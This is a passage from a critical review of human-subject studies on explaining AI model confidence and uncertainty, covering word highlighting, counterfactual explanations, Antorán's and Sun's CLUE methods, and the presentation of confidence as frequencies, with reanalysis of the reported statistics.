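The workers' ratings of how much the words matter are also doubtful, because the model's confidence in many of the predictions probably couldn't rise much. A model's average confidence can't differ from its accuracy by more than its expected calibration error. BERT classified 97.0% of the comments correctly, and its calibration error after temperature scaling was 0.9 points, so its average confidence was between about 96% and 98%. Deleting words could therefore add no more than about 4 points on average. For film reviews, the same calculation gives an average confidence of between 88% and 94%.

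If the 30 random examples per model were typical, words that "largely limit" the confidence can't have been as common as the 72.6% figure suggests. The workers had seen the model's probability, so they could have noticed that removing words could barely raise the confidence for a comment already at 98%. They may instead have been rating how strongly the highlighted words counted against the label. The sample may have contained many uncertain predictions by chance, but Chen and colleagues don't give the confidences for the texts the workers saw.

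Answers to the third question are also hard to judge for high-confidence texts. If deleting two words raises the confidence from 98.0% to 98.1%, "yes" is literally correct, but a worker who says "no" has hardly misunderstood the model. Chen and colleagues don't say how large a change had to be to count, or whether they ran the model on each shortened text to find the right answer. Running the model matters for Sampling Shapley, because removing a word with a negative score, like "bad" in "Not bad, funny", can fail to raise the confidence.

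### The number of answers behind each percentage

It is also unclear how many answers each score is based on. Three datasets, two models, 30 examples and five workers already account for 900 answers, which leaves none for a second attribution method. Some scores, such as 67.50% and 82.50%, are impossible with either 30 or 150 answers. Nine of the twelve pairs of scores would fit 30 answers each and the other three would fit 40, but the paper does not explain why the numbers would differ.

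Thirty answers would make the scores very imprecise. For BERT on film reviews with leave-one-out, the 86.67% score on confidence would be 26 right answers out of 30, with a 95% confidence interval (in the statistical sense) from 70% to 95%. The 63.33% score on labels would be 19 right answers, with an interval from 46% to 78%. The gap between the two scores is one of the largest in the table, and by itself it would be barely statistically significant.

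Several of the other gaps amount to very few answers. On RoBERTa's comments with leave-one-out, 83.33% against 80% would be 25 right answers against 24. Four of the nine comparisons in which the confidence question came out ahead would depend on one or two answers each. Nine wins out of twelve isn't overwhelming evidence either, since if the two tasks were equally hard, one or the other would win at least nine about 15% of the time.

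With 150 answers per score, the interval for 86.67% would shrink to 80–91%. But that calculation treats the answers as independent, and five workers judging the same text are likely to make some of the same mistakes. More answers also wouldn't solve the base-rate problem, because workers who habitually said yes would still score high.

### What people can predict without an explanation

The label question also has a base-rate problem. About 90% of the Wikipedia comments in the test set are nontoxic, so always guessing "nontoxic" would match the model roughly nine times out of ten. The workers scored between 60% and 86.67%. BERT's accuracy on film reviews is 91%, so a person who ignored the highlighting and classified every review correctly would agree with it 91% of the time. The workers scored 63.33% and 67.50%. They may have relied on the two or three highlighted words instead of reading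 a long review, in which case the label explanations could have made them worse at the task.

To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the same texts with nothing highlighted. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a way to measure an explanation's effect. Someone sees a model's answer to one question and predicts its answer to a changed version of that question, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The explanation's effect is how much the predictions improve.

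In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran such a test with 28 volunteers. GPT-4 answered yes/no questions and explained its answers in words. The volunteers correctly predicted 61.4% of its answers to changed questions without the explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of about 14 answers over 700 questions. Their confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, which suggests that people can feel they understand a model better without getting much better at predicting it.

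Accuracy depended far more on how Hong and Roth changed the questions than on whether people saw an explanation. People were right 82% of the time without an explanation when the change only swapped a word like "all" for "some", but accuracy was 36% when it altered an assumption behind the question. In the easy cases, many people guessed that the model would repeat its first answer. A score of about 80% can therefore come from applying a simple rule of thumb to easy questions, which is a reason to be careful with the 81.2% in Chen's study.

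Some test questions can also be answered from general knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model that explains why a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and a follow-up question about whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Predicting the model's answer to the follow-up mostly requires knowing what information it has about dollar bills. Similarly, anyone who speaks English can guess that "dreadful" counts against POSITIVE. A correct guess shows that the model uses the word in the ordinary way, but the person may have learned nothing new about the model.

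### Editing a text to lower the model's confidence

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had people rewrite a text to lower a model's confidence, which is harder than predicting how the confidence would change. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People are about 60% accurate at this, while a logistic regression (a simple model that adds up a weight for each word) reached 87.8% and BERT 89.8%. Ordinary knowledge of English therefore doesn't help much in guessing which words the models rely on.

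The study had 173 participants, with about 25 in each group, and took 90 minutes. For each review, a participant:

1. guessed whether the model had labelled it genuine or fake;
2. saw the model's label and confidence;
3. had three minutes to edit the review so that the model became less confident, with the confidence updating after each edit.

Participants saw 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test review after every two training reviews. During training, most groups saw highlights showing how much each word mattered to the model, while control groups saw none. Nobody saw highlights on the test reviews, so people had to apply what they had learned to a new text. Participants earned $20, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each review whose label they flipped.

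To stop people from simply wrecking the text, the rules required the edited review to describe the same experience of the hotel. People could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they could not add a complaint about unfriendly staff. The researchers threw out submissions that deleted half the original words or rewrote almost everything, and checked the rest by hand.

For logistic regression, the highlights showed the model's own word weights. For BERT, Arora and colleagues tried two standard attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model to BERT's outputs on slightly altered versions of a text, and integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along a path from a blank input to the real one. A third group saw word weights from a linear "student" model trained to imitate BERT on about 13,700 other hotel reviews. A fourth group saw those weights and the student's 20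 strongest words for each label.

| Model | Help during training | Labels guessed correctly | Confidence reduction in training (points) | Confidence reduction in test (points) | Labels flipped in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | None | 53.1% | 8.0 | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | Word weights | 54.5% | 21.3 | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 10.7 | 9.2 | 12.4% |
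| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 10.2 | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 16.5 | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT | Student's word weights | 60.5% | 22.6 | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT | Student's weights and word lists | 55.7% | 29.9 | 23.6 | 31.6% |

With logistic regression, people who had trained with the word weights lowered the model's confidence by 3.0 points more on the test reviews than the control group did. Arora and colleagues call this statistically significant at the 5% level, but their table of estimated effects lists 2.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, as significant only at the 10% level. The benefit was over 13 points during training, when people could see which words to change.

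LIME and integrated gradients gave no clear benefit on the BERT test reviews. The student's word weights did better, with an estimated gain of 5.0 points, though that interval also includes zero (−0.7 to 10.7). Only the group with the word lists showed a clear effect, of 14.3 points (8.7 to 19.9). About 18% of this group's insertions on test reviews contained words from the lists, so people had evidently remembered some of them. A general lesson about which words BERT associates with each label thus transferred to new reviews much better than explanations of individual predictions, the kind Chen's workers saw.

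Editing is a stricter test than a yes/no question because no single answer is right nearly every time. Participants have to find words that matter and replace them in ways that keep the meaning but change the model's confidence. The size of that change also allows partial credit, so the test can distinguish a slightly useful explanation from a very useful one. Because the control group could also edit and watch the confidence change, any difference between the groups comes from the explanations.

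People in every group guessed labels hardly better than chance, and no explanation clearly improved their guesses. Those who had seen the word lists lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points but guessed its label correctly only 55.7% of the time. Knowing what moves a model's confidence therefore seems partly separate from predicting its label, so an explanation could plausibly help with one and not the other, as Chen and colleagues believe. But the highlights in the editing study explained labels, and the task was to lower confidence. An equivalent test of confidence explanations would have people practise with the uncertain words highlighted and then try to raise the model's confidence on new texts.

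The editing records also show that people readily act on highlighting. With LIME, 67% of first substitutions were in the most strongly highlighted fifth of the words, compared with about 20% expected if participants had edited words at random. This was the highest share for any method, but the LIME group did no better than the control group, even while the highlights were visible. People who assume that a highlighted word must matter would also tend to say that removing it would change the model's confidence.

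## Explaining confidence by changing the facts of a case

In the hotel-review study, people lowered a model's confidence by trying one edit after another. A counterfactual explanation saves users this search by giving them a change to the facts that would have led to a different output. Most counterfactuals explain labels. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that they would have gotten the loan with an income of $45,000 instead of $30,000. Le and colleagues use them to explain confidence, by looking for changes that alter the confidence but not the label.

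*Explaining the Uncertainty in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Le, 2023) compares the two kinds of counterfactual using a model that predicts whether an employee will leave a company. A label counterfactual might be that the model would have predicted "stay" if the employee had been 45 instead of 25. A confidence counterfactual might be that the model's confidence in "leave" would have been 40% instead of 70% if the employee's daily rate of pay had been 400 instead of 300.

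### Searching for a change that keeps the label

The user first picks a confidence threshold $T$, for instance by asking why the model is 70% confident and not 40% or less. If $x$ is the original case, $x'$ a changed version of it and $U$ the model's confidence, the method looks for

$$\arg\min_{x'} \Bigl(\|x - x'\|_{1,w} + |U(x') - T|\Bigr)$$

under three conditions:

- $U(x') > T$ if the threshold is above the original confidence;
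- $U(x') < T$ if the threshold is below it;
- $x'$ gets the same label as $x$.

The first term in the formula adds up the changes to the features. It divides each change by the feature's typical spread in the data (the median absolute deviation), so that years of age and weekly working hours can go into one sum. The second term favours cases whose confidence is close to the threshold. Because confidence only ranges from 0 to 1, this term probably matters most when two changes are about equally large. If the user doesn't choose a threshold, it defaults to the original confidence.

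The income example from Le and colleagues describes a married 63-year-old with a high-school education who works 12 hours a week in a service job. The model predicts an income below $50,000 with 57.8% confidence, and the threshold is 45%. The confidence is again a margin. The table also lists the log-odds of the label, the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the other label's.

| Occupation | Confidence | Probability of "below $50,000" | Log-odds |
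|---|---|---|---|
| Service (original) | 57.8% | 79% | 1.32 |
| Skilled specialty | 42.1% | 71% | 0.90 |
| Manager | 30.1% | 65% | 0.62 |

Both alternatives lower the confidence below 45% without changing the label. If every change of occupation counts as equally large, the formula should rank "skilled specialty" first, because its confidence of 42.1% is closer to the threshold. Le and colleagues use "manager" instead in their sample explanation, but the user sees both alternatives.

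The model is a logistic regression, so each fact adds a fixed amount to the log-odds. Moving from service to manager lowers the log-odds of "below $50,000" by 0.70 for anyone. This person would need a drop of 1.32 to reach zero, where the label flips, so neither of the other two occupations would change the label by itself. A label counterfactual would have to change something else. A confidence counterfactual can show a fact's effect even when it is too small to change the label.

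### A table or a graph

Le and colleagues designed two ways to present the results, a table and a graph. The table has one column for the original case and one for each alternative, with a dash wherever a value stays the same and the confidence at the bottom. The graph plots the confidence for each value of a single feature, such as occupation or age, while everything else about the person stays fixed. For a numerical feature, the values run from lowest to highest in equal steps.

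The table can show changes to several features at once, which the graph can't. But the graph includes values that don't cross the threshold, so it is easier to see which category has the highest confidence or whether confidence rises with a numeric feature. Making the graph also doesn't require a search for the smallest change.

The formula for the graph doesn't require the label to stay the same, so the margin can rise again after the label flips. A reader could then mistake growing confidence in the opposite label for growing confidence in the original one.

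### The experiments with 180 crowdworkers

Le and colleagues ran the same experiment in two domains, with 90 Mechanical Turk workers in each. In the income domain, the model predicted whether a person earned more or less than $50,000. In the human-resources (HR) domain, it predicted whether an employee would leave. Each model used seven features. In each domain, the researchers randomly assigned 30 workers to see no explanation, 30 to see tables and 30 to see graphs.

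Every worker answered ten questions. In each, they read descriptions of three people with the same predicted label and chose the one they thought the model was most confident about. In one question, the three were 25-year-olds with bachelor's degrees who differed only in occupation (service, manager or skilled specialty). Workers in the explanation groups also saw one or two tables or graphs, depending on how many features differed. At the end, all the workers rated their trust in the model, and those who had seen explanations also rated how satisfying the explanations were.

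A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2, and "I don't have enough information to decide" scored 0. Guessing at random among three people therefore lost a point per question on average, and answering raised a worker's expected score only if they were more than two-thirds sure. However, workers received $7 plus 20 cents for each point above zero, so a worker with no points could guess without losing money. Part of the gap between the groups could come from control-group workers who guessed and lost points.

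Both versions improved understanding and trust in both domains compared with no explanation. Le and colleagues summarise these results as *p* < 0.005 and *r* > 0.41. The effect size *r* is calculated by comparing every worker who saw explanations with every worker who did not. It is the share of pairs in which the worker with explanations scored higher, minus the share in which that worker scored lower. Leaving ties aside, an *r* of 0.41 means that the worker with explanations scored higher in about 70% of pairs. An earlier version of the paper, *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2022), lists the effects separately.

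| Effect compared with no explanation (*r*) | Income, table | Income, graph | HR, table | HR, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

The summary figure of 0.41 fits the results for understanding, but two of the four trust effects are smaller. The explanations helped understanding more in the HR domain than in the income domain, possibly because the control group could use everyday knowledge about incomes. Most people know that managers tend to earn more than service workers, but few would know how a daily rate of pay affects a model's confidence that someone will resign.

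The trust results are also less certain than their *p*-values suggest. The earlier paper reports all four as below 0.001, but with 30 people in each group, an *r* of 0.21 corresponds to a *p*-value of about 0.16. The reported value would make sense if the analysis had treated each person's eight trust ratings as independent observations, which would overstate the evidence. If the analysis counted people instead of ratings, the table's effect on trust in the income domain would not be statistically significant, but the other three effects would be.

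The graph and the table did not differ significantly on understanding in either domain. The graph did better on trust (*r* = 0.26) and satisfaction (*r* = 0.28) in the income domain, but neither difference was significant in the HR domain. If the sample size in the income tests is also the number of ratings instead of the number of people, the correct *p*-values would be about 0.08 and 0.06, so the graph's advantage is doubtful even in that domain. Le describes the difference between the two versions as minimal on all three measures.

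### Errors in the written answers

After each question, the workers wrote why they had chosen their answer. Le and colleagues discarded 88 poor-quality texts from the explanation groups and sorted the remaining 1,112 by the reasoning used. Most of the reasoning accompanied correct answers, but the errors show how people misread the explanations.

Most explanations in the HR domain used numbers for categories, such as job levels, and many workers wrongly assumed that confidence rose or fell steadily with the number. One wrote that a higher job level meant higher confidence, although the graph version of the explanation showed that confidence peaked at level 2. This mistake accounted for 39 of the 41 errors about categories among workers who saw the table, and 21 of the 27 among those who saw the graph. Nobody made it in the income domain, where the categories had names.

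Others chose the value closest to an example they had seen. One question asked about employees with daily rates of 200, 201 and 247. In the table, the model was most confident that an employee would leave at a rate of 400, so one worker chose 247 because it was closest to 400. But confidence rose as the rate fell, so the right answer was 200. This mistake accounted for seven of the 11 errors about numerical features with the HR table and none with the graph.

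In the income domain, 56 of the 64 errors came from reading the explanation backwards. Workers chose the person with the lowest confidence instead of the highest, or reversed the direction of a trend. Five more errors were on a question where the model's confidence was 93% for a manager and 91% for a skilled specialist. The same two occupations are 12 points apart for the 63-year-old, although the difference in log-odds is about the same (0.26 and 0.28). A fact with the same weight changes confidence less when confidence is already close to 100%, so users may think the fact hardly matters.

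Workers also gave different reasons for declining to answer depending on whether they saw the graph or the table. Of the coded reasons, 15 with the graph and 3 with the table were that the values in the question fell outside the range shown. Another 21 with the table and none with the graph were that the people in the question differed from the person in the explanation. For example, one worker who had seen how pay affected the confidence for a sales representative wasn't sure that the same applied to lab technicians. It does in a logistic regression, but the worker's caution would have been justified in a model where the effect of pay depends on the job.

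Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, found that people also have more trouble with numerical features in label counterfactuals. Their 127 participants learned to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. They understood explanations about categories, such as a full or empty stomach, more readily than explanations about numbers, such as body weight. The income tables fit this pattern, since 20% of the coded reasons about numerical features were errors, compared with 11% for categories, leaving out the workers who declined to answer. For the HR tables, the figures were 12% for numerical features and 19% for categories, so numbering the categories may have removed their advantage.

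In the drink-driving study, people found counterfactuals more satisfying and trusted them more than plain causal explanations such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units". But they predicted the app's decisions no more accurately with counterfactuals. The crowdworkers' higher trust may therefore come partly from liking counterfactuals as a form of explanation.

### What the control group did not see

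The control group saw only the three people in each question and their shared label, with no explanation of the label, so the experiments cannot show whether confidence explanations are better than label explanations. A label counterfactual could well have helped too. Someone who learns that becoming a manager pushes the prediction towards "above $50,000" can work out that being a manager lowers the model's confidence in "below $50,000".

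The control group also saw no confidence figures, while both explanation groups saw one for every alternative. With a table like the one for the 63-year-old, a worker could answer the question about the three 25-year-olds just by finding the occupation with the largest figure and picking the person who has it. In 92% of the coded reasons for correct answers about categories, workers relied on the examples and mentioned no general relationship. A fourth group that saw the confidence for a few similar people, chosen without a counterfactual search, would have shown how much of the gain came from the figures.

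The gain might not last, since the workers could look at the explanations while they answered. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, tested this with 236 people who estimated house prices with the help of an AI model. One group saw no explanation. The others saw either scores for the importance of each feature, a single counterfactual, or counterfactuals with a range of values for each feature. While the model's prediction and the explanation were visible, only the group with ranges estimated prices significantly better than the group without explanations. In the next part, participants saw only the facts about a house and predicted what price the model would give, and no group did significantly better than another. These explanations were about the predicted price, not confidence, but the results are a reason to doubt that the crowdworkers would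 have done as well once the tables and graphs were gone.

### Antorán's CLUE

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) had already used counterfactuals to explain uncertainty. Their method, Counterfactual Latent Uncertainty Explanations (unrelated to Sun's CLUE), looks for the smallest realistic change to an input that would make the model certain. They designed it mainly for Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many plausible versions of a network. For classification, they measure uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction.

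Changing an input directly can produce noise that the model happens to be sure about, much as deleting words can leave a meaningless fragment with high confidence. Antorán's CLUE reduces this risk with a variational autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress inputs into short codes and rebuild them. The method works as follows:

1. The autoencoder turns the original case $x_0$ into a code $z$.
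2. It rebuilds a case $\mu(z)$ from the code, and the Bayesian network's uncertainty about that case is $\mathcal{H}$.
3. The program adjusts the code to lower the sum of the uncertainty and the distance $d$ from the original case:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \mathcal{H}\bigl(y \mid \mu(z)\bigr) + d\bigl(\mu(z), x_0\bigr)$$

4. It repeats the second and third steps up to 35 times, and the user sees how the final case differs from the original.

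The distance can include a penalty for changing the prediction, but Antorán and colleagues set it to zero in their main experiments. Their counterfactuals can therefore change the label, which Le and colleagues do not allow. Repeated searches from one ambiguous handwritten digit can produce clear examples of several different digits. These examples show what makes the digit ambiguous, but they also resemble label counterfactuals. A stronger penalty kept more labels the same but generally removed less uncertainty.

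Antorán and colleagues recommend explaining the label when the model is certain and explaining the uncertainty when it isn't. They reason that an uncertain prediction may depend on accidents of training, such as the network's random starting weights, and that an explanation of that prediction would then reflect the same accidents. The argument is plausible, but their user study did not compare the two kinds of explanation.

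The study tested whether people could predict when a model would be uncertain. For each question, they saw one case that the model was uncertain about and a similar one that it was certain about, then judged whether it would be certain or uncertain about a new case. In one example from a dataset on reoffending, the model was uncertain about a young man with one prior conviction and certain about a young man with none. The two men also differed in race and in whether they had reoffended before. The new case differed from the certain one only in race.

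There were four versions of the survey, each with a different source for the certain case:

- Antorán's CLUE;
- a person who picked a similar real case;
- a random draw from the test data;
- local sensitivity, which changes the uncertain case by a single step in the direction that reduces uncertainty fastest.

Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version. They answered 18 questions, nine about reoffending and nine about law students' academic performance.

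| Source of the certain case | All questions | New case certain | New case uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antorán's CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Picked by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Local sensitivity | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

Unlike the yes/no question in Chen's study, this test had a good mix of "certain" and "uncertain" as right answers. The percentages imply that the model was certain about ten of the 18 new cases and uncertain about eight, so always answering "uncertain" would have scored 44%. Students in the other three groups strongly favoured that answer, probably because someone in a pilot study had paired each new case with a similar-looking uncertain one. Students using Antorán's CLUE were much better at recognising the cases that the model was certain about, which accounted for nearly all of the overall gain.

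The largest reported *p*-value is about 0.00002. The *p*-values match a calculation that treats all 180 answers in each group as independent, although each student gave 18 of them. Antorán and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence violates their tests' assumptions. A 20-point lead is still large, but ten students per group is a small sample, and people without training in machine learning might find the task harder.

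In this study, every group saw which of the two example cases the model was certain about, so the gain can't have come from that information alone. The same is true of a smaller study with images of handwritten digits. Antorán and colleagues trained a model without any sevens that had a dash through the stem or fours that had a closed top, so the model was uncertain about them. Five students saw example digits marked as certain or uncertain, and correctly predicted the model's certainty for 67% of new digits. Another five also saw how each uncertain digit would have to change for the model to become certain, and were right for 88%.

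## Which explanation people say they want

Chen and colleagues ended their crowdworker study with a vote because an explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without being the one they would choose to see. They report that 71% of workers preferred to see confidence explanations. This is the most direct vote on the question, but the paper gives two different descriptions of what the workers voted on.

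### Both explanations, or one instead of the other

The main text describes a vote on whether to include confidence explanations in addition to label explanations, which is a choice between one explanation and two. But according to the list of questions in the appendix, workers were last asked which type of explanation "can help you better understand the model prediction", which is a choice between a label explanation and a confidence explanation.

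The same people could easily answer these questions differently. For the film review that the model called POSITIVE with 69% confidence, seeing "dreadful" and "hard" as well as the favourable words is more informative. But someone who could see only one list might well keep the favourable words, because the other list doesn't explain why the model answered POSITIVE. Suppose that, of 100 people, 50 want both explanations but would keep the label explanation if they had to choose, 21 want both but would keep the confidence explanation, and 29 want only the label explanation. Then 71% would vote to add confidence explanations, even though 79% prefer label explanations.

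The appendix describes the question as multiple choice but doesn't list the options. If there were only two, 71% would show a clear preference for confidence explanations over label explanations, which is more than Chen and colleagues claim. If "both" was a third option, the 71% could combine the people who chose it with those who chose confidence explanations alone. In the main text, Chen and colleagues discuss only adding confidence explanations, so it seems safer to treat the result as support for having both.

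People tend to choose extra information in such a vote when it takes no extra effort. The workers had already read both explanations, and their pay didn't depend on their answers. In everyday use, a second explanation takes time to read and may distract from the first. Some participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of what explanations end users want from AI systems, preferred to see the prediction first and look up its uncertainty on demand or at the end. One said they needed longer to understand what the numbers meant, and others needed the researcher to explain them. A vote could account for this burden by keeping both explanations the same length, for instance by offering either four important words or a mix of two important words and two uncertain ones.

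Workers may also have voted for the confidence explanation partly because they wanted to see the model's probability. According to the appendix, they judged the important words without seeing that probability, and saw it only with the uncertain words. Someone who liked knowing that the model was 69% sure could have voted for the confidence explanation without caring much about "dreadful" and "hard".

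Chen and colleagues also don't say how many different workers took part, and one worker could assess many explanations. If the 71% came from 900 independent answers, the 95% interval would be 68% to 74%, but if it came from 31 people, 22 of whom voted in favour, the interval would be 53% to 84%. A majority would still be likely with 31 people, but it could be small.

Chen and colleagues also report average quality ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, of 3.7 for leave-one-out and 4.0 for Sampling Shapley. These are probably ratings of label explanations, although they appear in a paragraph about how well people understand confidence explanations. The only question in the appendix with a 1-to-5 scale is how much sense the important words make, while the rating question about uncertain words has a scale of 1 to 3. Label ratings would also fit the prediction tasks, where switching to Sampling Shapley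 improved workers' scores on labels far more than on confidence. Either way, the ratings compare two ways of scoring words, so they can't show whether people liked confidence explanations better than label explanations.

### How Sun's CLUE writes a confidence explanation

A list of uncertain words is a very basic confidence explanation, and people might feel differently about one in full sentences. Sun's CLUE produces such explanations for fact-checking. Its designers cite interviews in which professional fact-checkers wanted to see the work behind a model's decision, especially where the evidence conflicts, so that they could decide what to check next. Once the method has computed the entropy over the possible verdicts on a claim, given two pieces of evidence, it builds the explanation in three steps:

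1. The program looks for related passages in each pair of texts, using one of the model's attention heads. An attention head is a component that computes how much each token draws on every other token. For token $p$ in one text and token $q$ in the other, the strength of the link is the average of the weights in the two directions:

$$a'_{p,q} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(A_{p,q} + A_{q,p})$$

A clustering algorithm groups strongly linked tokens, and neighbouring tokens in a group form a passage.

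2. A second language model, GPT-4o, marks each pair of passages as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
3. The three most strongly linked pairs go into a prompt, along with three worked examples. The original model then states its verdict and explains how each pair affects its confidence.

Suppose the claim is that vitamin C prevents colds. One piece of evidence is a trial in which people who took vitamin C caught as many colds as anyone else, and the other is a study in which marathon runners who took it caught fewer. The explanation might be that the trial conflicts with the claim, that the study of runners agrees with it, and that this conflict lowers the model's certainty. A reader would then know to check whether the runners' results apply to other people.

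Sun and colleagues choose the passages using the attention head that matters most to the model's answer, so the passages are those linked to the verdict. They don't use the entropy to choose passages or include it in the prompt.

A second version of the method, called steering, also intervenes while the model writes. In 100 attention heads, it reduces the weight on everything outside the chosen passages to a hundredth of its original value, then rescales the weights. This makes the text follow the passages more closely, though still loosely. With Qwen2.5-14B, which wrote the explanations for the human study, steering raised the share of chosen pairs mentioned from 33% to 44% on health claims and from 20% to 28% on general claims.

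### Ranking three explanations of the same uncertainty

Sun and colleagues recruited 12 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. They used 40 claims, half from a set of health claims paired with scientific abstracts and half from a set collected from fact-checking websites. The model wrote three explanations for each claim, one with each of the two versions of Sun's CLUE and one with a plain prompt. For the plain prompt, the model had to find the most influential passages by itself and describe their effect on its confidence.

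Each participant worked through ten claims, which means that three people judged each claim. They saw the claim, the evidence, the verdict, the model's certainty and the three explanations, labelled A, B and C in random order. They then ranked the explanations on five criteria:

- helpfulness for checking the claim;
- coverage of the important points;
- non-redundancy, or freedom from repeated and irrelevant material;
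- consistency with the claim and the evidence;
- overall quality.

Participants could give the same rank to two explanations that looked almost identical. The table shows how often each method came first and its mean rank, where lower is better. The last row shows what random rankings without ties would produce.

| Criterion | First places, plain prompt | First places, both CLUE versions | Mean rank, plain prompt | Mean rank, CLUE | Mean rank, CLUE with steering |
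|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 28.1% | 73.0% | 2.03 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| Coverage | 27.5% | 72.2% | 1.97 | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Non-redundancy | 25.2% | 76.2% | 2.05 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Consistency | 29.0% | 72.1% | 1.88 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Overall quality | 32.5% | 67.8% | 1.97 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| Random ranking | 33.3% | 66.7% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that people consistently preferred their method, and note that its explanations came first about twice as often as those from the plain prompt. But two of the three explanations came from their method, so random ranking would have produced the same ratio. On overall quality, the method came first almost exactly as often as chance would predict. On the other four criteria, it beat chance by 5 to 10 percentage points.

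The mean ranks are a fairer comparison because they treat the two versions separately. Both versions beat the plain prompt on every criterion, but not by much. If the 120 rankings were random, the gap between two mean ranks would have a standard error of about 0.13, and the largest gap in the table is 0.22. The criteria also aren't independent, since someone who likes an explanation will probably rank it highly on most of them. On the claims from fact-checking websites, the plain prompt ranked slightly ahead of the unsteered version on helpfulness and consistency.

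Participants rarely agreed on how to rank the three explanations. Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's *W*, which is 0 for no agreement and 1 when everyone gives the same ranking. They report 20 values, one for each criterion in each of four sets of claims, and 16 are below 0.1. They attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of the task and to differences in how people took in the information. It could also mean that the explanations were too similar for the ranking to matter much.

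It is even less clear which of the two versions of Sun's CLUE people prefer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) describes a trade-off in which the steered version follows the chosen passages more closely but people find the unsteered version more helpful. In the published rankings, however, the steered version is slightly ahead on helpfulness, and the unsteered version leads on overall quality by 0.02 of a rank. One participant ranking the steered version first instead of third on a single claim would have closed that gap.

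All three explanations were about uncertainty, and Sun and colleagues told participants so. The rankings are therefore modest evidence about which confidence explanation people prefer. They can't show whether people would prefer a label explanation, because no participant saw one. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare their explanations with a confidence figure alone or with phrases such as "I'm not sure".

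### Adding a confidence figure to a label explanation

Most applications that communicate uncertainty just state a number. Zukerman and Maruf (2024) tested what people think of adding such a number to an explanation of the predicted label in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*. They asked crowdworkers to imagine living in a retirement village that had bought an AI system to predict residents' risk of coronary heart disease. They had 86 participants after discarding unreliable responses.

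In each of four cases, participants read a patient's details, guessed whether the patient was at risk, and then saw the system's prediction with a label explanation. In one case, the explanation was that the patient was at risk because of her age and high triglycerides, even though her blood pressure was optimal. Participants rated how likely they were to accept the prediction on a scale of 1 to 7. They then saw the system's confidence in the prediction and rated their likelihood of accepting it again.

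The researchers expressed the system's confidence in two ways. In the percentage version, the AI was, for example, 90% confident based on its past performance. The frequency version gave the same percentage and added that the AI had been right for 180 of 200 residents with the same age, blood pressure and triglycerides. Of the participants, 29 saw only the percentage version, 28 saw only the frequency version, and another 29 saw both, always with the percentage first. The researchers made up the figures, using a confidence of 90% or 65% and a comparison group of 200 or 20 people.

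Participants in the first two groups then said whether the added information would improve the label explanation in each of four ways. People who had seen both versions chose the one that would improve it more, or answered "either" or "none". The table shows the number of answers in favour of each version, and each row includes four answers per person.

| Improvement | Percentage group (116 answers) | Frequency group (112 answers) | Saw both, chose percentage (of 116) | Saw both, chose frequency (of 116) |
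|---|---|---|---|---|
| More complete | 88 (76%) | 100 (89%) | 14 (12%) | 90 (78%) |
| More relevant or less misleading | 87 (75%) | 74 (66%) | 8 (7%) | 83 (72%) |
| More helpful for understanding the AI | 89 (77%) | 92 (82%) | 17 (15%) | 85 (73%) |
| Better for deciding whether to accept | 92 (79%) | 100 (89%) | 10 (9%) | 90 (78%) |

Across the first two groups, between 71% and 84% of answers rated the extra information as an improvement. Chen's 71% is the lowest figure. The comparison is rough because the tasks were so different, but it suggests that a majority of that size is not unusual when something is added to a label explanation, even something as simple as a sentence with a percentage.

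The two versions did about equally well when separate groups judged them, and none of the four differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. When the same people saw both, they preferred the frequency version by at least five to one. They preferred it by 83 to 8 on relevance, although the separate groups had rated the percentage version slightly higher on that measure.

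The frequency version includes the percentage, so this comparison, too, tests whether people want more information or less. The frequency version was also always shown second, and Zukerman and Maruf acknowledge that its greater length may have influenced the ratings. But the extra information is useful, because being right about 180 people out of 200 is much better evidence than being right about 18 out of 20, for which the 95% interval runs from 70% to 97%. Participants who saw only frequencies seem to have understood this, since their acceptance rose by 0.43 points on average with the larger comparison group and fell by 0.23 with the smaller one. There was no such clear effect among people who had seen the percentage first.

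The confidence figure itself affected acceptance most. In the separate groups, a confidence of 90% raised acceptance by 0.50 points and one of 65% lowered it by 0.25. Acceptance did not differ significantly between percentages and frequencies, although people who compared the two overwhelmingly judged the frequency better for making decisions. There is some evidence that frequencies can help in other ways. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024), people who saw a calibrated frequency changed their confidence in their own decisions more moderately than people who saw uncertainty in other forms. In some situations, their confidence also better matched whether they were right.

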